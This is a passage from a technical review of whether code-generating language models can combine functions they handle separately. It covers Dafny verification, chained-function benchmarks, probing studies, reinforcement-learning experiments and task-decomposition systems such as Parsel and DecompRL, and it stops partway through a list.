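The gap between single functions and combinations is even wider in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) built programs by joining two to five functions from programming exercises, removed the contracts and asked models to write them. In the version published in 2026, the best model succeeded on only 2% of these programs in eight attempts, whereas models verify more than 58% of programs on earlier single-function benchmarks.

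In one example from Xu and colleagues, a function adds up the digits of a number. The model's contract for it didn't guarantee a result of at least 0, which the next function requires. The program would still run correctly, since a sum of digits can't be negative. But the verifier checks each call against the contract, so it rejected the program. Xu and colleagues attributed 39.2% of a sample of 900 failures to contracts that were too weak, too strong or inconsistent.

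The comparison with earlier benchmarks greatly exaggerates the effect of combining functions, because Xu and colleagues deliberately chose more complicated functions. Half of their programs need seven or more loop invariants (statements that stay true each time a loop repeats), while programs in the main earlier benchmark need about two annotations on average. They didn't test the chosen functions one at a time, so p, the success rate on a single function, is unknown and p^N can't be calculated.

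*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison because it used an early form of the same benchmark and also tested models on simpler programs, most of which need only one or two functions. GPT-4o verified 12.1% of the simpler programs and 0.3% of the combined ones, so its main problem was Dafny itself, even before any combining. This isn't surprising, as *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) found more than 3,000 times as many Python files as Dafny files on GitHub.

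Xu and colleagues argued in 2025 that failure across so many models points to a limit in their basic design. Yan and colleagues' other results make this unlikely. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the simpler programs, first with examples and then by rewarding it for contracts that the verifier accepted and that were at least as strong as the reference ones. With no change to its design, the model then verified 14.0% of the combined programs in a single attempt, although it had not trained on any. Still, it verified 84% of the simpler programs, and only 7.7% of its answers to the combined ones had contracts as strong as the reference. Both combination and the harder functions may contribute to the gap between simpler and combined programs.

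The low scores also come from models working without help. Breen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 correct its proofs using the verifier's error messages, which raised its success rate on an existing Dafny benchmark from 54.6% to 88.9%. They didn't test this on Xu and colleagues' programs.

### One answer for a whole chain

In CodeWalk's other two kinds of task, the model gives one short answer about a chain of functions. The baseline p^N fits these tasks poorly because a model can misjudge one function and still give the right answer.

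In the speed tasks, the model must choose which of seven categories describes how a program's running time grows with the size of its input. It can't assess each function in isolation, because a function that turns n items into n² items gives the next one far more work. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 68.8% for one function to 57.5% for three and 35.0% for ten, well above the 33% and 2% that p^N predicts. Fang and colleagues kept only chains whose answer differs from that of their slowest function, so a model can't succeed by finding that function and ignoring the rest. This selection makes the chains harder than the single functions for a reason unrelated to length. Qwen's success rate fell from 53.8% to 3.8% when a second function was added, but almost all its failures on chains were runs that reached the time limit.

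In the equivalence tasks, the model determines whether two Java programs, each a chain of N functions, always give the same result. If p is a model's accuracy with one function, its predicted accuracy with N functions is p^N. With ten functions, Kimi-K3 got 73.3% right, above the predicted 62%, while GPT-5.6-Sol got 72.3%, below the predicted 89%.

Both models nearly always recognised programs that differed, even with ten functions, but they reported false differences between equivalent programs more often as the number of functions grew. Combining the results for the two kinds of program hides this pattern. To recognise equivalence, a model has to judge every pair of functions correctly, so p^N is a suitable baseline for the equivalent programs. The table compares the results with this baseline, assuming a 7% chance of seeing a false difference in each pair.

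| Equivalent programs recognised | 1 pair | 2 pairs | 3 pairs | 10 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, 7% error per pair | 93% | 86% | 80% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 98% | 81% | 79% | 46% |
| Kimi-K3 | 98% | 83% | 86% | 51% |

The measured scores are close to the predicted ones. The scores for one pair are slightly higher than predicted, but they come from only 43 equivalent pairs, where the difference between 93% and 98% is two programs. Accumulated errors are therefore enough to explain these failures, without assuming that the functions interfere with one another.

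### Do models work out the intermediate result?

To judge a chain without running it, a model has to keep track of what each function passes to the next. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied whether models do this in much simpler tasks, such as giving the birth year of a book's author from its title. The natural way to answer is to find the author first, then the birth year.

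Earlier researchers used the term "compositionality gap" for the share of cases where a model gets the combination wrong, out of those where it gets both steps right separately. A later study measured this gap across four tasks and found that it fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. Models trained to reason at length before answering had smaller gaps than comparable models that answer at once. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

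Khandelwal and Pavlick then looked inside the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and they translated the model's internal state after each layer into the words it was closest to producing. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, such as "auténtico" for "bogus", the English opposite ("authentic") usually appeared partway through. But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name hardly ever appeared, even when the answer was right.

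On a scale from 0 to 1 for how clearly the intermediate result appears in the model, 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the model mostly seems either to work out the intermediate result or to skip it. The paper doesn't give a single figure for how often it works the result out. Whether it did so had little to do with how often it was right. It tended to skip the intermediate result in tasks where the step from its internal representation of the question to that of the answer was much the same for every example.

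A direct jump from film to birth year could be a memorised fact or a learned shortcut that works for new examples. The method can also miss an intermediate result that the model represents in some other form. These findings apply only loosely to programming, because a model that writes a program for B(A(x)) doesn't need to compute A(x) for any particular x. The computer does that when the program runs. The findings apply more closely to the speed tasks, where the model has to track the amount of data passed from one function to the next.

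### Training on combined tasks

If models fail combined tasks partly because they lack practice, training on such tasks should help. Fang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3.5-9B on its own successful attempts, after giving it eight tries at each task. They started with single problems, then added tasks with two and three parts. They tested the model on tasks that weren't used in training, and the bug-repair test tasks also came from different projects.

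| Task | Before training | After single problems | After all three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, one bug | 44.6% | 63.4% | 66.9% |
| Repair, two bugs | 18.3% | 42.7% | 52.4% |
| Repair, three bugs | 7.4% | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| Equivalence, one pair | 76.6% | 93.1% | 96.4% |
| Equivalence, two pairs | 68.0% | 86.9% | 89.5% |
| Equivalence, three pairs | 38.9% | 53.8% | 56.3% |

Most of the improvement came from practice on single problems. After that stage, the model fixed 63.4% of single bugs. If its chance of fixing each bug were independent, it would score 40% on tasks with two bugs, and it scored 42.7%. Its improvement on pairs was therefore about what its improvement on single bugs would produce. But with three bugs it scored 8.7%, far below the expected 25%. The test set had only 53 repair tasks, so a few very hard ones could be responsible.

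Practice on combined tasks added another 10 points on tasks with two bugs, but only 4 on tasks with three. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that combined tasks are useful for training. They may be, but the model had also done two more rounds of training since the single problems. A fair comparison would give it the same amount of extra practice on single bugs.

### Could recall explain the failures?

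None of these researchers tested whether the models had memorised their answers, so what follows is an inference from how the tasks work.

The bugs in CodeWalk and their fixes come from public projects. If GPT-5.6-Sol had fixed the single bugs by recalling the official fixes, it could have recalled two or three of them and applied them all, because the official fixes work together in every task that CodeWalk kept. It might also have recalled a later version of the whole file with every bug fixed. Recall could also solve the proofs, because restoring each function's original contract and proof steps solves the whole chain. A model that depends on recall should therefore be fairly good at these combinations.

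Recalling the solutions to the parts is enough to solve a combined task in CodeWalk, though it may not be in EvoEval, where the model has to write a new program. GPT-5.6-Sol still failed more than a fifth of CodeWalk's three-bug tasks. Either it hadn't solved the single bugs by recall, or it could no longer recall the fixes once the bugs appeared together. The second is possible, since StarCoderBase also failed some problems whose solutions were in its training data. A model might recall a particular fix when it sees one failing test but not when it sees a mixed list of tests.

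The failures in ChainSWE are harder to attribute to recall. Of the failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a file, most happened because an earlier fix did less than the official one. A model that recited the official fix would have made every change in it, including those the bug report doesn't mention, so the code that the later tests depend on would have been there.

CodeWalk could provide a more direct test. Each of its bugs has a date, so researchers could compare combinations of bugs fixed before a model's training data was collected with combinations fixed afterwards. The model would have to fix the bugs in both groups equally often when given them one at a time. It should then do better on the older combinations if it can still recall fixes when bugs are combined, and worse if it can't.

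## What do experiments with known training data show?

Some researchers make sure that a combined task is new to a model by controlling its training. They either train a small model from scratch on data they generate, or take an existing model and teach it invented material, such as functions with meaningless names. Much of an existing model's earlier training remains unknown, but it can't have included the invented material.

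### Can training on programs produce concepts?

Xia and colleagues' suggestion would be much more plausible if next-token training taught a model only which pieces of text tend to follow which. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested whether this is all it teaches. They used Karel, a language for teaching beginners, in which programs steer a robot around a grid. Their programs use only five commands (move forward one square, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up) and have no loops or conditions.

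In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 350 million parameters solely on text containing 500,000 randomly generated programs of six to ten commands. Before each program, the text showed five grids and what each looked like after the program had run, but never the grids between commands. The researchers tested the model on 10,000 new sets of grids by having it write programs that produce the changes. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs were correct.

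The sets of grids were new, but many of the programs were not. Five commands allow only 15,625 (5⁶) programs of six steps, and if all lengths were equally common, the training text contained nearly all of them. The short programs are a better test. On the same assumption, half of the test problems came from programs of one to five steps, which never occur as whole programs in training. Even if all the model's failures had been on these problems, it would have solved about 85% of them. It could have answered some with a stored six-step program that does the same job, for instance by turning left and then right again. But as training went on, its programs became shorter on average than the reference programs, so it wasn't simply reproducing the kind of program it had trained on. (Greedy decoding may explain part of this.)

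Jin and Rinard used probes to find out whether the model keeps track of the robot. A probe is a small separate system trained to predict a particular fact from a model's internal numbers. As the model wrote each command, the probes predicted the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether an obstacle blocked its way. In the second half of the model's training, the probes' accuracy rose together with the share of the model's programs that were correct.

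However, a probe could give the right answer even if the model stores only a list of the commands so far, because the probe itself could learn what each command does and work out the robot's state from the list. As a control, Jin and Rinard worked out where the robot would have been if "turn left" meant "turn right" and vice versa, then trained a new probe to find these states from the same internal numbers. If the model stored only the commands, the swapped states should be as easy to work out as the real ones. In a more drastic version, they reassigned all five commands, so that "turn right" meant "move forward", for example.

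| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest (linear) | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Intermediate | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Most complex | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did better with the real meanings than with the reassigned ones, which Jin and Rinard take as evidence that the model represents what the commands do. The largest gaps are the least reliable, because the reassignment also makes the robot harder to follow, even from a complete list of commands. Under the real meanings, the two marker commands leave the robot where it is, but after the reassignment every command turns or moves it.

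Swapping left and right avoids this fault, but the gaps are only two to six points. Some of this difference may come from the finished grids in the prompt, which show where the robot ends up under the real meanings. When Jin and Rinard replaced these with empty grids, the gap between the real and swapped meanings shrank to less than one point. The model had never trained on such prompts, so this result may understate what it normally represents. A probe can also find the swapped state by mirroring the real one, so a small gap doesn't rule out a real representation.

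Jin and Rinard also tested for memorisation. Every training program has at least six commands, so the training text never shows the grid after only one to five. If the model were recalling positions from training, the probes should do better from the sixth command on. But the most complex probe's accuracy on position fell steadily, from 93% after one command to 75% after five and 74% after six, as expected if errors accumulate. The simplest probe's accuracy on direction jumped from 52% to 60% at the sixth command, which suggests some recall. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model both recalls grid states and computes them.

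Training on program text can therefore teach a model something about what the commands do, though this control measures that only roughly. This model had trained on hundreds of thousands of combinations of its five commands, so a harder test is to teach a model the parts one at a time.

### Teaching a model to combine functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of Meta's smaller models, 25 functions that change a string of text. For example, one removes repeated neighbouring letters and another removes vowels. Applied in that order, they turn "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "ths". The functions have names such as `func_16`, so the model can't guess from the names what they do. The model has to work out itself what the functions return, rather than write a program as it would in EvoEval.

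The training had two stages:

1. The model receives the code of a single function and works out its result for many strings. The researchers keep the correct answers, delete the code from the prompts and train the model on what remains, so that it has to learn what each name stands for.
2. The model receives only names. The researchers train it either by reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer, or by rejection fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce its own correct answers.

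For the second stage, the functions were divided into two groups. The model was trained on one group and tested on the other, so every combination in the test was new to it.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

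The model in the top row is the most relevant to memorisation. It got about 90% of single-function problems right, and it can't have been reproducing stored answers, because the strings were random and mostly new. Yet its scores on two and three functions are far below the 81% and 73% expected if errors on each function were independent. A model can therefore generalise two functions and still fail to combine them, so such a failure doesn't show that it memorised the individual functions.

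Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort a model's answers to three-function problems by type of error. Before any training on pairs, more than half of the answers ignored the combination, for example by analysing only one of the functions, and over 35% got wrong how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs, no answer ignored the combination and 28% were right. The most common error was then a mistake within a single function. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) reports a similar difficulty in models that learn from examples in the prompt. These models have to recognise that a task is a combination and match each skill to its step.

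Yuan and colleagues describe the ability to combine functions as a new skill. The first stage of training may instead have suppressed an ability that Llama already had. After training on more than 100,000 answers that each deal with one function, a model might well explain one function and stop. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with their code in the prompt, would help settle this. Either way, the model failed even though it had learned the functions, and training on pairs removed many of the failures.

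Training on pairs also helped with longer chains, raising the model's success rate on four functions from 1% to about 15%. Each extra function still roughly halved its success rate, much as each extra string operation did for Codex in 2021. Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How does RL induce skill composition?*, warn that researchers often confuse combining skills in new ways with handling longer problems. Yuan and colleagues' tests with three or more functions measure both at once. Their 64% on pairs of held-out functions is cleaner evidence of new combinations, because those problems are no longer than the ones in training.

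On problems with five functions, the lead of the model trained with reinforcement learning over the untrained model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with roughly a thousand. This counts against the view of some researchers that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. If they were right, the untrained model should catch up when it has many attempts.

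The benefit even carried over to a different task. In Countdown, a model has to reach a target by combining given numbers, such as 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. Yuan and colleagues taught Llama the basics of Countdown in the first stage but used only string functions in the second. On problems with three numbers, it scored 17% with no second stage, about 20% after reinforcement learning on single string functions, and 35% when that stage also included pairs. A model that had practised combining string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. The training seems to have taught a general habit of working through several steps, which helps only if the model already knows the individual steps.

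### Skills that stayed separate

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, obtained a more discouraging result in mathematics. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 problems for each of two skills, then tested it on problems that require both. In one case, the training problems ask for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers or for the roots of a polynomial. A test problem then asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

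x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4.

The two polynomials factor into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1. Training did not improve the model's performance on problems of this kind. In most of the other pairings, training greatly improved the separate skills but raised scores on the combined problems by only a few points. Sun and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning fits a model too closely to the patterns within each skill.

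In *OMEGA*, Sun and colleagues deliberately excluded combined problems that merely apply one skill after another, as in B(A(x)). In the polynomial problem, the model has to realise that polynomials too can have common divisors, which neither set of training problems teaches. *OMEGA* therefore resembles COMBINE more than COMBINE-NAIVE, and a difficulty mismatch could explain part of its results too.

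The model also hadn't mastered every skill. Training raised its score on rotating polygons from 13% to roughly 80%, but its score on a pattern-matching task rose only from 6% to 22%. On problems that combined these skills, it scored 20% after training. If all three figures come from the same trained model, that is close to the independence baseline of about 18%, the product of the two separate scores after training.

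Each set of combined problems had only 20 to 50 questions, so a gain of 7.5 points, one of the two largest, amounts to between two and four questions. The combinations also may not have been new to Qwen. The researchers kept them out of their own training, but common divisors of polynomials are a standard textbook topic that Qwen's earlier training may have covered.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model in *OMEGA* didn't learn to combine skills because its training never rewarded it for doing so. Their own results fit this explanation, since reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach Llama to combine functions either.

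*Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (Thomm et al., 2024) reported that LLaMA-type models needed more examples to learn a combined task than to relearn all its parts from scratch. A model that reused the parts it already knew should have needed far fewer.

### Why reinforcement learning sometimes fails

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) included combined problems in reinforcement learning, but this worked in only one of two conditions. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10, where counting returns to 0 after 10, so 7 + 5 = 1. Each prompt gave the numbers new symbols, which made the model's existing knowledge of arithmetic harder to use.

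In one two-part problem, an unknown number times 5 gives 5, so the number is 1. The model must then find a second number that gives 1 when added to the first, so the second number is 0.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained two versions of a model on worked solutions to single problems with two to five steps. One version's training also included worked solutions to two-part problems. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The version that had trained on two-part problems improved substantially, but the other didn't improve at all, even though it could solve the parts. They note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

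| Study | Combinations in earlier training | Reinforcement learning on | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None of these functions | Single functions | Little ability to combine |
| Yuan and colleagues | None of these functions | Pairs | Large gain, including on longer chains |
| Sun and colleagues | Unknown | Two separate skills | Little or no gain in most cases |
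| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None of this arithmetic | Three to five parts | No gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Two-part problems | Three to five parts | Substantial gain |

These results may differ because the first combined problems used in training had different numbers of parts. Reinforcement learning can reward only the successes a model produces. Yuan and colleagues started with two-part problems, and their model made 16 attempts at each. At a success rate of 5%, at least one attempt would succeed on 56% of the problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from single problems to problems with at least three parts, with eight attempts at each. If their model's initial success rate was 0.1%, it would have succeeded at least once on fewer than 1% of the problems. Repeating Krishnamurthy and colleagues' reinforcement learning on two-part problems would test this explanation.

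The studies also differ in scale and in the form of their problems. Llama, which Yuan and colleagues used, has about five times as many parameters as Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model. Yuan and colleagues used 50,000 problems in the second stage, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues used about 1,000. Yuan and colleagues wrote their problems as nested function calls, which are common in published code, so Llama had probably been trained on a great many of them before it learned the invented functions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' problems, in which one part passes a symbol to the next, have a less familiar form.

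In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose that worked solutions and reinforcement learning play different roles. Worked solutions show a model operations in use. But if every solution that removes repeated letters also reverses the string afterwards, the model may learn the two operations as a single routine, because nothing in the solutions separates them. It could then reproduce the routine but not use either operation separately elsewhere, which is close to functional recall. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts vary, and rewards favour those that use the right operations.

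The theory also makes clear why reinforcement learning needs something to start from. Suppose that a share q of the model's attempts contain a useful step, such as passing the first function's result to the second, and that this step raises the chance of success by Δ. The step is then more common among successful attempts than among all attempts, by an amount proportional to

q(1 − q)Δ.

If 10% of attempts contain the step, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time compared with 20% for the rest, the step appears in 25% of the successful attempts. Training on those successes makes the step more common. If the model never takes the step, this training can't reinforce it.

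Kong and colleagues tested the theory on string functions like those of Yuan and colleagues. Reinforcement learning on combinations taught the individual functions as effectively as direct training did, and the model could also use them in combinations it hadn't seen. When the researchers left a function out of this stage, further training on that function alone didn't make up for the omission, but training on combinations that used it did. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practising those skills separately may not be enough for combined tasks.

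The best results came when the worked solutions covered every part and reinforcement learning concentrated on combinations absent from those solutions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a similar division of labour using arithmetic problems that can be solved forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Each method suits some problems better. A model that had learned both methods at first chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning on harder problems taught it which one to use, and its score on those problems rose from 47% to 96%. Models that had learned only one method reached 51% and 58%.

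Training on correct solutions may still help with combined tasks. Fang and colleagues' model improved on CodeWalk after training on its own successes. Rejection fine-tuning may have done badly for Yuan and colleagues partly because the model had so few correct combinations to learn from.

### Can a model make its own combined examples?

If a model can solve the parts of a problem, it could use its answers to build a worked example of the whole. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, using small models trained from scratch. A model answers two or more simple problems, a fixed rule joins the answers, and the model trains on the result as the answer to a larger problem. It then repeats the process with larger problems.

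In one task, the model finds a route through a grid of rooms, starting with single rooms and adding one room per round, up to 13. In another, it adds whole numbers, starting with three to seven digits and going up to 23. In both tasks, training on composed answers let the model solve problems well beyond its original range, while training on its own direct answers to the larger problems brought little or no such improvement.

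The method depends heavily on how well the model solves the parts. A model that got 99.4% of single rooms right solved 80.9% of grids with 2 to 13 rooms, while one that got 79.9% of single rooms right solved 19.4%. Accumulated errors account for most of that difference. If each room failed independently at the single-room error rate, the models would average about 96% and 25%. They fell short of these averages by about 15 and 6 percentage points.

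The joining rule can also give wrong answers. To add 1133 and 2244, the model can add 11 and 22, then 33 and 44, and join the results to get 3377. For 1160 and 2245, the same rule joins 33 and 105 to get 33105, but the correct sum is 3405. Training on such errors eventually made the model worse. Shin and colleagues then removed every example in which a digit had to carry from one block to the next, and progress resumed. The model could also solve large sums with a carry between blocks, although its composed examples contained none. It had trained on carries elsewhere in a number and apparently applied what it had learned to the new position.

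The model didn't generalise in the same way on a third task, finding the longest run of one symbol in a string. When "01111" and "11200" are joined, the correct answer is a run of six ones, but the rule can only choose the longer of the two separate runs, which has four. Removing these cases left the model with no examples of the longer runs that form at a join. Its overall accuracy on the task was high, but that average would have hidden its near-zero accuracy when such a run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either part. The same training method therefore produced a rule that worked in new positions for addition, but on the run task it produced answers that stayed within the range of the examples.

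Shin and colleagues also applied the method to short command-line programs. In one example, `head -5 | sort -r`, the first command outputs the first five lines of a text, and the vertical bar passes them to the second, which sorts them in descending order. The initial model had learned each command separately. Training on composed programs helped it write programs longer than any it had trained on, but it did less well with commands missing from the composed programs. This matches Kong and colleagues' finding that a model needs to practise a part in combination, this time in code.

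Training on composed examples can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Shin and colleagues report that brief training on them helped most on tasks that the model rarely solved on its own. The examples would serve the same purpose as the two-part problems in *Select and Improve*, but nobody would have to write the solutions.

### From toy tasks to large code models

Yuan and colleagues' counterexample shows that a model's trouble with combined problems doesn't by itself mean that it failed to generalise the parts, whatever the model's size. The counterexample doesn't show that GPT-4 or any other code model failed for the same reason.

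The success rates on these toy tasks don't carry over to large code models. A large code model has trained on vast numbers of programs in which one function uses another's result, so it has had far more practice at combining than a model that has just learned 25 functions one by one. GPT-4 solved three-quarters of the plain COMBINE-NAIVE chains whose parts it could solve, whereas Llama solved under a quarter of the pairs before it had practised them. Llama also had to carry out both functions itself, while a code model leaves that to the computer. The toy tasks also have a fixed list of parts with clear boundaries, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that realistic problems seldom divide so neatly.

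Lack of practice at combining tasks could still explain some of the failures on EvoEval, and the types of error could help test this. With practice, Llama's errors shifted from ignoring or misreading the combination to slips inside a single function. GPT-4's answer to the merged grading problem has slips like these in both halves. One answer is weak evidence, but the programs that models wrote for COMBINE are public, so researchers could sort the failures in the same way. If most are slips within the halves, more practice at combining would do little for these models, and those slips would still need explaining.

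The toy experiments also require a model to produce a whole solution in one answer. In practice, code models often work inside a harness, software that calls a model repeatedly and can pass results from one call to the next. The title of *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) suggests that a harness may be able to do some of the combining that the model can't.

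## Does splitting a task into parts help?

A model that fails a task but solves every part once someone has divided it must know the concepts involved. It probably failed because it had trouble planning the program, writing something that long or keeping track of several parts at once. EvoEval's recomposition percentages may reflect such cases, since models sometimes solved both halves of a problem they had failed. A model that doesn't know how to do one of the parts should gain little from splitting, and *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports this for questions that take several steps to answer.

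A model that succeeds after a task is split may know the parts by functional recall, so its success doesn't show that it synthesised them. Splitting can also help by revealing the method, and ready-made parts leave the model less to write. Many systems that split tasks make more attempts, which can also raise their success rate.

### Ready-made parts

EvoEval's TOOL_USE set has 100 problems that come with working helper functions. For example, a problem that asks how often each vowel occurs comes with a function called `check_vowel`. The problem descriptions don't mention the helpers, and models don't have to use them. Xia and colleagues also ran the problems without helpers, and models solved 28.6% on average. Adding the helpers raised this to about half, a relative increase of 81.3%.

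The models could evidently fit a finished part into a larger program. It is unclear whether they could have written the part themselves, because a helper supplies some of the code and also suggests the method. Giving the model only each helper's name and description would separate these two effects.

Helpers raised the success of base models by 122.0% and that of instruction-tuned models by 60.4%. These relative figures exaggerate the contrast because the base models started lower. But in the ten pairs of models that Xia and colleagues compare directly, the base versions caught up considerably, and some overtook their tuned counterparts. They suggest that instruction tuning uses mostly self-contained programs, which give a model little practice in calling existing functions. If so, the tuned models' smaller gain is closer to an effect of distribution shift than of memorisation.

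### Parsel

In Parsel, the 2022 system that did well on chains of string operations, models write the parts themselves. For contest problems, Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-3 and Codex, which are now several generations old:

1. GPT-3 describes a solution in English and explains why it should work.
2. Codex turns this into an outline of functions, with a short description of each and an indication of which function calls which.
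3. Codex writes several versions of each function. It works from the descriptions of any functions this one calls, not from their code.
4. A search program joins one version of each function into a complete program and tries different combinations until one passes the tests.

Writing 16 versions of each function costs roughly as much as writing 16 whole programs, but gives far more combinations to test.

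Parsel solved 25.5% of the contest problems in the APPS collection, compared with 14.5% for the best earlier result. To test whether the English plans were responsible, Zelikman and colleagues had Codex turn the same plans directly into whole Python programs, with the same amount of generated code. This solved only 6 of 100 sampled problems, all of which Parsel also solved, so the plans alone don't explain the gain. However, Parsel tested far more programs, and its success kept rising with the number of combinations it tried.

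On HumanEval, extra attempts account for most of the improvement. GPT-4 solved 67% of the problems with one answer and 85.1% with Parsel, which wrote about 28 versions of each program's functions and used model-written tests to choose among the results. When GPT-4 wrote 32 whole programs per problem instead, and the same tests were used to choose among them, it solved 81.1%. Parsel's advantage over that method was four points, or six or seven problems.

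The gap was wider when a problem counted as solved if any program passed. When GPT-4 generated 128 programs' worth of code, it solved 84.1% of HumanEval with whole programs and 93.9% with Parsel. Eighteen problems were solved only with Parsel. In a sample of 50 problems, the ones GPT-4 couldn't solve alone needed an average of 4.2 functions, compared with 2.8 for the rest, which suggests that the number of parts was an obstacle.

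GPT-4 solved two problems only without Parsel. For one of them, `decode_cyclic`, its programs matched a solution printed in Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper, apart from the comments. Zelikman and colleagues see this as possible contamination, which would fit with GPT-4 failing to write the same program in pieces. But recitation can't explain the eighteen problems that GPT-4 solved only in pieces.

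### Equal amounts of text

*DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026), a successor to Parsel, shows more clearly when splitting helps. It uses reinforcement learning to train models to write outlines and then the separate functions. The table gives the share of 279 LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen 2.5 7B solved when every method could generate the same number of tokens per problem.

| Tokens per problem | Whole programs, no extra training | Whole programs, standard reinforcement learning | Split programs, DecompRL |
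|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 16% | 29% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 32% | 25% |
| 50,000 | 30% | 38% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 33% | 40% | 44% |
| 500,000 | 39% | 44% | 48% |

Splitting does worse than whole-program methods at budgets of 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, but better from 50,000. At the largest budget, it led the best whole-program method, which had been trained for success over many attempts, by only two points. The budgets are equal in generated text but not in programs tested. Decugis and colleagues tested up to 4,096 combinations per outline, so splitting is partly a way to get more candidates from the same amount of text.

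Splitting can also cause errors, because the model writes each function without seeing the others and loses anything the outline leaves out. If the outline doesn't say whether a function returns a number or text, two sensible functions may not fit together. Before the special training, splitting lowered Qwen's pass@1 by three points, and even after training it did worse than the original model on easy problems. Decugis and colleagues point out that models have had little training in writing programs this way, since only 65% of the solutions in one contest training set contain any functions. In *Revisiting the Impact of Pursuing Modularity for Code Generation*, Kang, Seo and Kim (2024) found that modularity, or dividing a program into functions, was not a core factor in how well models generate code.

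### Who makes the plan?

If models fail because they can't plan, a correct plan should help much more than one they write themselves. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues tested this in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026), using small models trained from scratch on a simple language for changing lists. One model predicts what the list should look like after the next step, and another writes the operation that produces it.

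In one task, [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] has to become [14, 4]. The program subtracts 2 from every number, giving [7, −1, 2, −2, −1], then keeps the positive numbers, giving [7, 2], and doubles them.

The models were trained on programs of up to four steps. On five-step programs, they solved 33.3% of tasks using predicted intermediate lists and 79.8% using the correct ones. The same model wrote the operations in both cases. The models could therefore write most of the operations in programs longer than any in training, and failed mainly because the predicted lists were wrong. The correct lists reveal part of the solution, so the 79.8% measures only how well the models carry out a plan.

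A correct split isn't always the most useful one. Zenkner and colleagues also trained the planning model to choose steps that are easy for the other model. This raised success on five-step programs to 40.7%. Across 2,000 tasks of all lengths, the models also solved about 63 that they had failed even with the correct lists. A model can therefore fail a part because the split doesn't suit it, which is another reason to be cautious about failures on EvoEval's DECOMPOSE problems.

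In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) gave 19 full-sized models 83 contest problems that weren't on the major contest websites, which reduces the risk of contamination. On average, the models solved 23.2% with no plan, 23.1% after writing their own, and 37.7% with an expert's explanation of the solution. GPT-5, the strongest, solved 67.5%, 68.7% and 83.1% respectively.

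Planning was an obstacle, but asking a model to plan didn't remove it. Hadhoud and colleagues note that a flawed plan can commit a model to the wrong method, and o3's score fell from 51.8% to 45.8% when it used its own plans. The expert's explanation may also have supplied a concept that the model lacked, so solving a problem with its help is weaker evidence that the model already had everything it needed. Even with the explanation, most models failed most problems, so turning a method into working code was a separate difficulty.

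One model can also plan for another. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B solved 37.7% of recent LiveCodeBench problems using plans from a larger model. Qwen3-32B, eight times its size, solved 27.4% without a plan. The plans contained no code, so the small model had to write the programs itself.

### Splitting after a failure

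Khan, Gulwani and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Compositional Program Synthesis*, split a task only after the model has failed it, and use the failed program to decide where. In one task, the model has to work out from examples how to turn "17 Bruce Pl, East Kilbride, Glasgow G75 0PU" into "17 Bruce Pl, G75 0PU". GPT-4o's program wrongly kept the city. The system can then do any of the following:

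- keep the program's first step, which splits the address at the commas, and ask for a program that does the rest
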